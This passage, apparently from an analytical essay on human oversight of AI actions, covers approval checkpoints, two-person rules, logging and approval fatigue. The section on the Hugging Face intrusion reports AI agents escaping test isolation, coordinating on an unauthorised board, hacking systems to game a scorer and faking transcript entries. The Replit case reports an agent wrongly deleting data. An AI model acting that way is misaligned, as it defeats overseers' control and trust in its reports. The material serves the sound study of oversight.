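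The person approving the step should see what it will destroy or disclose and how to undo it. A request for approval to delete backups might show the date of the newest copy stored elsewhere and when someone last restored it successfully. These facts should come from the backup system, because an AI that is wrong about the deletion may also be wrong about whether the data can be recovered, as Replit's agent was.

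A refusal point also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. An irreversible step should not go ahead just because the reviewer is away. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action proceeds unless the user has cancelled it. Urgent protective steps, like disconnecting the server in the earlier intruder example, should also run without an answer. A company can usually choose the default by asking which mistake would be easier to undo.

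Finally, she must not be penalized for refusing. Even a small penalty, such as having to fill out a ten-minute form to refuse when approval takes one click, can discourage her from questioning a request that merely looks doubtful. Rewarding staff for the number of requests they clear also encourages them to approve.

Meeting one of these requirements doesn't make up for missing another. A reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful deletions but has the authority to stop only half of those can stop 40% of all harmful deletions, so d is 40%. If she has no authority, d is zero however well she understands the request.

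### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

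None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and the later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

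Article 14 of the EU AI Act directly covers an overseer's information and ability to stop a system, and Article 26 covers the overseer's authority. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, a default for unanswered requests or protection for an overseer who refuses. Article 14 requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but it doesn't otherwise require a system to wait for consent before an irreversible step. A provider could therefore comply with a stop button that works only after the step has begun. An agent that tidies a company's servers or someone's inbox would usually not count as high-risk, so the Act would not have required a refusal point in either Lemkin's case or Yue's.

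## Do two readers protect better than one?

A refusal point can require two people's consent instead of one. If the administrator overlooks the stray space in the backup command, a colleague who also reads the command may notice it. How much protection the colleague adds depends on whether he catches errors she misses, and on whether either checks less carefully because the other is also checking.

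### Two-person rules and separation of duties

The best-known two-person rule governs American nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon, and both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states that the rule is meant to ensure that nobody can carry out such a procedure alone. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and neither may a guard at the entrance and someone working inside. Team members must immediately stop a wrong act. It is a violation for a person alone to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he touches nothing. In missile silos the equipment helps to enforce the rule. According to the article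 *Two-man rule*, a launch requires turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

Separation of duties comes from commercial accounting. David Clark and David Wilson (1987) turned it into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their example, a company divides a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different person does each part, a clerk who wants to pay a fake supplier needs accomplices. Their system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and anyone who certifies a program may not run it. They also suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

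A two-person rule has two people judge the same act, while separation of duties gives each person one part of it, and each may judge very little. Suppose the administrator approves deletions and her colleague holds the password. If he runs whatever she has signed, she can't destroy the backups alone, but only one person has looked for the stray space. The company gets a second opinion only if it also asks him to read the command.

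### The arithmetic of a second reader

Suppose two readers would each miss 30% of harmful commands when working alone, and a command runs only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, 9% of harmful commands (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both readers.

Often the misses aren't independent. Both readers may be tired, or rely on the same misleading description, or not know how the terminal treats a space. If a fraction *b* of each reader's misses has a shared cause, the share that gets past both is about

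0.3b + (0.3(1 − b))².

The first term is the chance that both readers miss a command for a shared reason, and the second is the chance that they miss it for separate reasons. With b = 0.5, the total is 0.15 + 0.0225, or about 17%. Engineers use this approach, called the beta-factor model, to estimate how often backup pumps and valves fail together.

| Share of misses with a common cause (*b*) | One reader misses | Two readers miss | Three readers miss |
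|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The formula assumes that the readers are equally good, that a shared cause always makes all of them miss, and that their other misses are independent. It also ignores the overlap between the two kinds of miss, but this matters little here, since an exact calculation for two readers with b = 0.5 gives 17.6% instead of 17.25%. Finally, it assumes that people check as carefully in a pair as they would alone, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

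When b is 0.5, adding readers cannot bring the miss rate below 15%. A company with two readers would therefore do better to give them different information than to hire a third.

Requiring a second reader's approval also blocks more legitimate commands. If each reader wrongly refuses 10% of them, independently, the pair refuses 19%. If one approval is enough, adding a second reader lets more harmful commands through. Two independent readers who each catch 70% of harmful commands would let through 1 − 0.7² = 51%, compared with 30% for one reader. Companies can end up with this arrangement unintentionally when an employee whose request is refused by one manager takes it to another.

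### Crews with an automated assistant

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended which button to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

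On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. A miss rate of 1.85 in six is about 31%, so a second observer whose misses were independent of the first's should have reduced it to roughly 10%, or 0.6 events in six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would probably have detected such a large drop, although it could have missed a smaller one.

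The aid was probably a shared cause of the two crew members' errors. In a separate experiment in Skitka's report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to signal, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. If both crew members rely on the aid to detect events, they will both miss the ones it fails to signal. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to tell the pilot in time.

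Teaching students about automation bias beforehand helped a little. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display significantly reduced this number. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events. The participants were students, but Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a NASA simulation with two-person crews of pilots, though that simulation had no solo pilots for comparison.

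### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) covered 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

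The review also found that only three studies said whether and how they had distinguished *independent* checks from *primed* ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 millilitres, can you confirm?"

Westbrook and co-authors made this distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked compared the observations with the patients' records.

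| | Doses for which the hospital required two nurses | Doses for which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| How nurses checked them | 92.5% primed, 1.0% independent, 6.5% incomplete or no double-check | 26.3% double-checked by choice |
| Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to without | 0.89 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Required double-checks made no detectable difference to errors, even though nurses nearly always did them. Only 36 of these checks were independent, so the study can't show how well the policy works when nurses follow it as intended. Voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors, perhaps because a nurse who asks for help has a specific doubt and her colleague takes it seriously. But nurses chose which doses to double-check, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

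Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. A very rough combination of the two studies suggests that nurses would spend about 124 hours on double-checks for each error prevented. That could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but hardly for a vitamin tablet. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* also defends judicious use of independent checks and attributes the weak evidence to a lack of good studies.

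Two people can also miss an error when they check the right item together. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could still have caught them at the double-check. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without recognising that it was wrong.

### Two readers of a mammogram

Second readers have a better record in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and recent studies have compared this with combinations of radiologists and AI.

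Karin Dembrower and co-authors (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. If any of the three flagged an image, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. This process found 269 cancers. The two radiologists had flagged 250 of them between them, missing 19 that the AI caught. The first radiologist and the AI had flagged 261 between them, missing eight that the second radiologist caught. The second radiologist seems to have been more likely than the AI to miss the same cancers as the first. The study couldn't count cancers that all three missed.

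Kristina Lång and co-authors (2023) used AI differently in a randomised trial of 80,033 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the AI first scored each image for risk, then one radiologist read most images and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the AI's scores, so their judgements weren't independent of the AI. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 244 cancers among 39,996 women, compared with 203 among 40,024 in the ordinary group. The final results, published in 2026 and covering about 106,000 women, also included cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening had missed. Even with fewer readings, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 1.76 without.

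These studies mostly compare one form of double reading with another, so they don't show how much a second reader adds to a single radiologist. But they suggest why second readers have done better in breast screening than on hospital wards or in simulated cockpits. A radiologist can judge the whole image without first hearing a colleague's answer, and the programme has a procedure for disagreements. In the other two settings, the second person had much less chance to form a separate judgement. In the children's hospital, the second nurse usually heard the answer first. In the cockpit, both people relied on the same aid, and one of them was doing arithmetic.

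### How extra people can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that adding guards could reduce security in three ways: common-mode errors (also called common-cause failures), social shirking, where people rely on each other, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected.

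Adding people can itself introduce a common-mode error. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly helping attackers, a force of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one who does. When an AI's command needs two approvals, the second approver can't approve a bad command alone. But he may leak confidential text he had to read to check it, and if he also has the password, attackers have one more person they can trick.

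In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, partly because of shirking or something close to it. Both pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, explains that the second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. An approval system could reproduce this mistake if its only button is labeled "Approve", because a colleague who clicks it to mean "I have seen this request" would appear to confirm that the request is safe.

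Two readers can lose the benefit of working together if both shirk. By the earlier formula, if half their misses are shared, two readers who each miss about 48% of harmful commands do no better than one careful reader who misses 30%. If all their misses are independent, the break-even rate is about 55%. Shirking could raise miss rates that much. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. If pairing doubled each reader's miss rate to 60%, the pair would miss at least 36% of harmful commands.

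*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's shirking argument depends heavily on how quickly guards slacken as more are added. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn compared this with models in which each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards act independently apart from this shirking.

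| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

A second guard helps in all three models. The models differ mainly on larger groups, and Bunn noted that no public data showed which was right. He found it implausible that a group of six guards would be useless, since many sites employ far more. He also pointed out that a site needs enough staff to have a two-person rule. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three problems, common-mode error and shirking, but a simulation can't show how strong these effects are in a real workplace.

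People could still cancel the benefit of two careful readers by overcompensating, that is, by giving the AI riskier work because they feel safer. Suppose a second reader cuts the share of harmful commands that get through from 30% to 17%, and a reassured manager then gives the AI jobs where each mistake does twice as much damage. Expected harm rises by about 13%.

### When both readers ask the same model

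Unlike the nurses and guards, two readers of AI output may both ask an AI whether the command is safe. If they ask the same model, one wrong answer can mislead them both, even if they work in different buildings and never speak.

As an invented example, suppose the two readers each catch 70% of harmful commands without help and share no blind spots. They then start consulting a model that mislabels 20% of harmful commands as safe. Each reader approves 90% of the mislabeled commands and 10% of the harmful commands correctly labeled dangerous.

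| | One reader misses | Two readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 9% |
| Both ask the same model | 26% | 17% |
| Each asks a different model, with independent errors | 26% | 7% |

The shared model improves each reader's individual performance, but nearly twice as many harmful commands get past both readers. A company that measured only individual performance would wrongly conclude that the model had improved its safeguards.

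Using different models helps less than the last row suggests if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of benchmark results. Two products with different names may also run on the same underlying model. The problem is worst when both readers consult the model that wrote the command. If it misunderstood which backups were current, it may repeat the mistake in its explanation to each of them. If an AI gives one of the approvals, the command has one fewer human reader.

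A company can avoid some of this by letting only one reader use AI and having the other check the facts directly, for example in the backup server's own records.

### Arranging two people around an AI's request

The company could combine a two-person rule with separation of duties before deleting the backups. It would divide the work as follows.

| Role | What the person or program sees | What they may do |
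|---|---|---|
| Requester | The conversation with the AI | Submit the command, but not approve or run it |
| First approver | The exact command, its history and the backup server's records | Approve or refuse |
| Second approver | The same facts from the original sources, but not the first verdict or the AI's argument | Approve or refuse, with a short reason |
| Executor | The approved command and both decisions | Run that exact command, or stop if anything has changed |

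The person who asked the AI for help is a poor choice of approver because they want the problem solved and the AI may already have persuaded them. If the second approver doesn't see the AI's argument, one persuasive message can't win over both people. The second approver can still learn the command's history from a record of the AI's actions that leaves out its argument for deleting the backups.

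The approvers should decide separately before they talk. The company should ask the second approver "Which of these folders could we do without?" so that he has to find an answer himself, whereas "The AI says these are duplicates, can you confirm?" gives him one to agree with. Once both have answered, they should compare their reasons, because one may know something the other doesn't. If they still disagree, the company should leave the backups alone.

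The executor can be a program, since its job is to enforce the decision. It should check that the command is identical to the one both people approved. Otherwise the AI or an employee could change the path after the second approval, and the program would run a command that neither person reviewed.

Having a second reader approve a step is worth the cost only if the step is serious. In the earlier example of deleting customers' databases, catching every harmful deletion would save £1,000 per deletion on average. If one reader misses 30% of the harmful deletions and two miss 17%, the second reader saves about £130 per deletion for about £10 of time. If the second reader just repeats the first reader's decision, the second reader saves nothing.

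The company can test which of these is closer to the truth by planting 100 harmless copies of bad requests among the real ones. If each reader approves 30 of the copies, an overlap of about nine would suggest that their misses are independent, an overlap of 17 that about half have a shared cause, and an overlap of 30 that the second reader adds nothing.

A small company that can't spare four people could have one person request the deletion, another approve it after checking the backup server's records, and a program run it. This gives up the second independent approval but keeps the requester from acting alone.

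### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies a two-person rule to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That could exempt some of the cases where a false match does the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

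The word "separately" should rule out one officer just countersigning another's verdict. But Article 14(5) doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict, or whether both may rely on the same image. The Act's introductory notes allow the person operating the system to be one of the two, and say that automatic logs may be enough to record their checks.

Two people comparing the same pair of photographs may easily make the same mistake. Face recognition software searches a large database for the most similar face, so if the right person isn't in it, the result may be an innocent lookalike who would fool almost anyone. A second officer who checks where the matched person was when the camera recorded the image would add more protection than one who compares the faces again.

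## What do written records let people do afterwards?

Suppose no one notices the stray space in the backup command, and running it deletes the backups. A record of the conversation can't restore them, but it can help the company find out what went wrong, prevent a repeat and decide who should pay. An investigator needs to establish what the administrator asked, what the AI answered, which version of the AI it was, who read the answer, and what that person decided and did.

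### Reconstructing the deletion

In this invented case, a disk fails in June and staff discover that the backups are gone. The server's command history shows that someone ran `rm -rf /srv/backups /old` at 16:52 on 14 November. The administrator's chatbot account contains a conversation from the same afternoon.

| Question | What the chat log contains | What the investigator needs from elsewhere |
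|---|---|---|
| What did she ask? | "The disk is nearly full. How do I delete the old backups?" | Anything she left out, such as a warning on her screen |
| What did the AI answer? | The command, with the stray space | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| Which version answered? | Often only a product name | The provider's record of the exact model, its instructions and any documents it consulted |
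| Who read the answer? | The account that received it | Evidence of who was at the keyboard |
| What did she decide? | "Thanks, running it now" | Her reasons, and anything a colleague told her |
| What did she do? | Nothing, unless she reported back | The server's command history |

A product name doesn't reliably identify the model version, because providers update models without renaming them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An investigator who repeats a question months later may therefore get a different answer.

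Comparing the chat with the command history shows who made the mistake. If the stray space appears in both, the AI wrote it. If it appears only in the command history, she added it while retyping. Without the chat log, the investigator would see only that a destructive command ran under her account, and she would probably get the blame.

The log's timestamps are better evidence that she didn't read the command carefully than that she did. If she ran it two seconds after the answer arrived, she almost certainly didn't check it. A gap of five minutes doesn't prove that she studied it, because she may have been doing something else.

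### What a machine's log adds

If the AI had run the command itself, the record could easily have been more complete. An agent's log can contain the request, the exact model, each command, its result and the time in one place. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which people seldom do. Developers can save that reasoning too, although it may not be what actually produced the action.

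The chat log is easier to read because its text was meant for a person, and a colleague can get through the conversation in a few minutes. The investigator can also ask the person who ran the command why she chose to, whereas an agent's log may show only the software account the agent used.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. No person approved the individual steps, so the AI was acting directly.

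Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face built the timeline with an AI model on its own hardware, because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Using its own hardware also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after the disclosure.

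Identifying the source of the intrusion took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to examine files that the agents had stored with a third company. The files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

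OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at the company on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents’ actions and reasoning.

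| Question | What the records supported | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | Agents also exchanged a small share of messages elsewhere |
| When did they act? | The order of the main events | Exact times, because most transcripts had only an approximate start and end |
| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it | Whether AI-written summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was |
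| Why did activity fall on 12 July? | Many agents' runs ended at about the same time | What ended them |
| Were the transcripts genuine? | At least 96 contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests | Whether subtler fakes escaped notice |

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

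This record was much fuller than anyone would have of 1,200 people, but it was very hard to read. The messages were strings of capital letters and abbreviations, and most transcripts were far too long for a person to read. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one.

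The two accounts also differ on tampering. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and METR may have been describing different copies of the logs, but neither explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

People did make some of the important decisions. On 27 June, after an earlier alert, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July. An investigator can ask these people why they let the test as a whole continue, but none of them decided to attack Hugging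 Face.

### Invented cases in court

The largest public collection of harmful decisions taken on AI advice comes from lawyers filing AI-written documents. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and people submit them to judges as real. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of rulings on such inventions. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

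The database's 2,184 entries include warnings and some cases where nobody confirmed that the person had used AI, so they can't all be counted as punishments. The database also leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed, so it can't show how common the problem is. Other trackers show the same problem on a smaller scale. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by 28 October.

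Courts usually catch these errors without a chat log, because the filing is itself a record and anyone can look up the decisions it cites. But courts often can't reconstruct how the errors got there. Vaquill found 587 American cases involving lawyers, and in 466 of them (79%) the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had to explain his method under oath and said that he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. His answers provided information that a chat log would have lacked, because even a complete log of all three reviews could not have shown whether he had also consulted a law book.

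Court filings sometimes include leftover text from a chat with an AI tool. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a brief that contained a line beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The judge cited that line as a sign that an AI tool had supplied the passage.

### The question can matter more than the answer

People may learn more from the request someone typed than from the text the AI returned. In an English assault case, the investigating police officer gave a victim's statement to Microsoft Copilot. *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță* reports that the officer asked for a document that would help secure the maximum sentence and was emotional enough to make the judge cry. Someone who saw only the finished statement might have taken it for the victim's own words. According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de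 yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, the officer lost a frontline post, and the appeal judges said that no police officer should prepare witness statements this way.

People may write to a chatbot as frankly as they would speak to a lawyer, but without the same legal protection. *Privilege* is the rule that lets clients keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of court. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Other courts may decide differently, particularly when a lawyer has told the client to use the chatbot. For now, if an administrator asks an AI whether deleting the backups was a crime, the conversation could be used as evidence against her.

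Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. In May 2025, a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order applied until September and covered many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

### Making a log hard to alter

A log is useful in a dispute only if both sides can trust it. An employee can easily edit an exported chat, and an agent that controls the computer where its log is stored may be able to edit the log.

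One defence is to chain the entries with *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and changing a single character changes the code completely. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone removes the stray space from entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. They could hide the change by recalculating the hashes in every later entry, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside organisation each night. A rewritten log would not match the hashes held there.

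A chain of hashes makes changes to a log detectable, but it doesn't prevent them or guarantee that an entry was true when it was written. In METR's investigation, some agents made the log show one command while a different one ran. A chain of hashes would have preserved the false entry. To catch such an entry, an investigator needs a second record from a machine the agent can't control, such as the server that received the command.

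### How long to keep it

Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but puts more private information at risk. If the AI tells the administrator about a colleague's cancer treatment, anyone who later gains access to the log can read about it. A company can reduce this risk by deleting the text after a set time and keeping only its hash, the date and the model version. If someone later presents a copy of the conversation, the hash will show whether it is genuine.

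Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. These duties, like the Article 14 oversight duties, now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

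In the example, staff discovered the November deletion in June, so keeping logs for six months would not have been long enough. The administrator's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so the Act would not have required a log. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify that the log must identify who read an output or what they decided. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match.

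### Deterrence

People may check more carefully if they know a record could expose them. In the earlier formula, this would lower the acceptance rate *a* and the execution rate *x*.

The fines for invented citations are probably too small by themselves to make lawyers check their briefs. Vaquill calculated a median of $3,000 among the American cases in which a lawyer or their client had to pay. Suppose a lawyer who files a brief without checking it has a one in 20 chance of such a penalty, for an expected cost of $150. Checking 60 citations at five minutes each takes five hours, or $500 of her time at $100 an hour. If she cares only about the fine, she will skip the checks. The risk of suspension or a ruined reputation may change her mind, but only if she knows that chatbots invent cases.

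The number of cases has kept rising despite the penalties. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. This doesn't prove that deterrence has failed, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than the number of cases, and judges may be checking filings more closely.

### Correction and the first disaster

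Records are most valuable when the same fault would otherwise cause harm again and again. Suppose a fault would cause *n* disasters if nobody fixed it, and each investigation has a probability *q* of leading to a lasting repair. The expected number of disasters is

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q.

| Chance that an investigation fixes the fault | 1 disaster without repairs | 3 disasters | 10 disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
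| 0% | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a mediocre investigation prevents most of the harm from a fault that would otherwise occur ten times. But no investigation can prevent the harm from the first occurrence, so it doesn't help if that occurrence is a disaster nobody can recover from, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

Records can help before a first disaster only if someone reads them in time and acts. OpenAI had alerts about its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Looking back, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The Decoder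 reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones. This could also let companies learn from each other's near misses.

Even when people read a record before harm occurs, they may not prevent it. The AI Incident Database describes a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's software had earlier flagged conversations in which the suspect described gun violence, and the company had reviewed them and banned the account. It had not seen a credible and imminent threat, so it did not tell the police until after the attack. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the shooting.

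### Compensation

A record can also help victims recover their losses by showing who caused them. In the New York trademark case, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Compensation moves a loss from one person to another without directly reducing the total harm, though the prospect of paying may make people more careful. It is also limited to what the responsible person can afford, so an administrator on an ordinary salary can't repay a company for the loss of all its data.

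### Does the reader get the blame?

A common objection to relying on a reader is that the record will show her name but not the names of the people who gave her an impossible job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a system she had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

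Of the 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database, 885 (59%) involve people representing themselves. A person without legal training may not know how to look up a case, or that a chatbot could invent one. Willison quotes the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, who points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer and calls it a scandal that cheap AI tools have failed so many of them.

Courts seem to make some allowance for this. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of the Canadian decisions in one analysis concerned people representing themselves, and that 77% of the proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. If both figures describe the same cases, at least 72% of the people representing themselves received a warning or no recorded sanction. But a penalty can hurt someone else more than the person at fault. In the trademark case, the court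 punished the lawyer's conduct by entering judgment against his client, who had not written the brief.

The objection is weakest when checking was easy. A lawyer has the training to look up a case, the professional duty to do so and usually the time. The objection is much stronger for an administrator who has to approve 400 interdependent server settings that she can't understand. An investigator can learn from her approval who clicked the button, but very little about who could have prevented the failure.

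A company can make an approval record fairer by including the conditions under which the approver decided. An entry such as "Approved by J. Smith, 16:52" names only Smith. If the log also records what her screen showed, how many requests she had handled that day and whether her manager had overruled her earlier refusals, an investigator can see what she was able to check. The company has little incentive to collect evidence against its own managers, so regulators or insurers may have to require it.

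## How quickly do convenience and trust wear these protections away?

Suppose the administrator reads every command carefully in her first week with the AI and finds nothing wrong. By the end of the year, she may be approving commands at a glance or no longer seeing them. Her company can lose the protection her review provides in four ways, often without anyone deciding to give it up.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the formula |
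|---|---|---|
| Approval becomes a reflex | She clicks "Approve" without reading | *a* rises towards 1 |
| Software takes over approval | A second AI decides which commands may run | *a* and *x* become 1, but the software lowers N by blocking some harmful commands |
| Text goes straight into a tool | A script sends the AI's replies to the terminal | *a* and *x* become 1, and *u* rises if nobody is watching |
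| The reader loses the skill to judge | She reads the command but has forgotten what a stray space does | *a* rises, and so does *u*, because she is also worse at repairs |

The AI may become more accurate over the same period, which would lower N. The company may then suffer less harm overall, even though its reader stops a smaller share of it.

### Accepting 93% of prompts

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, prompts users for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue.

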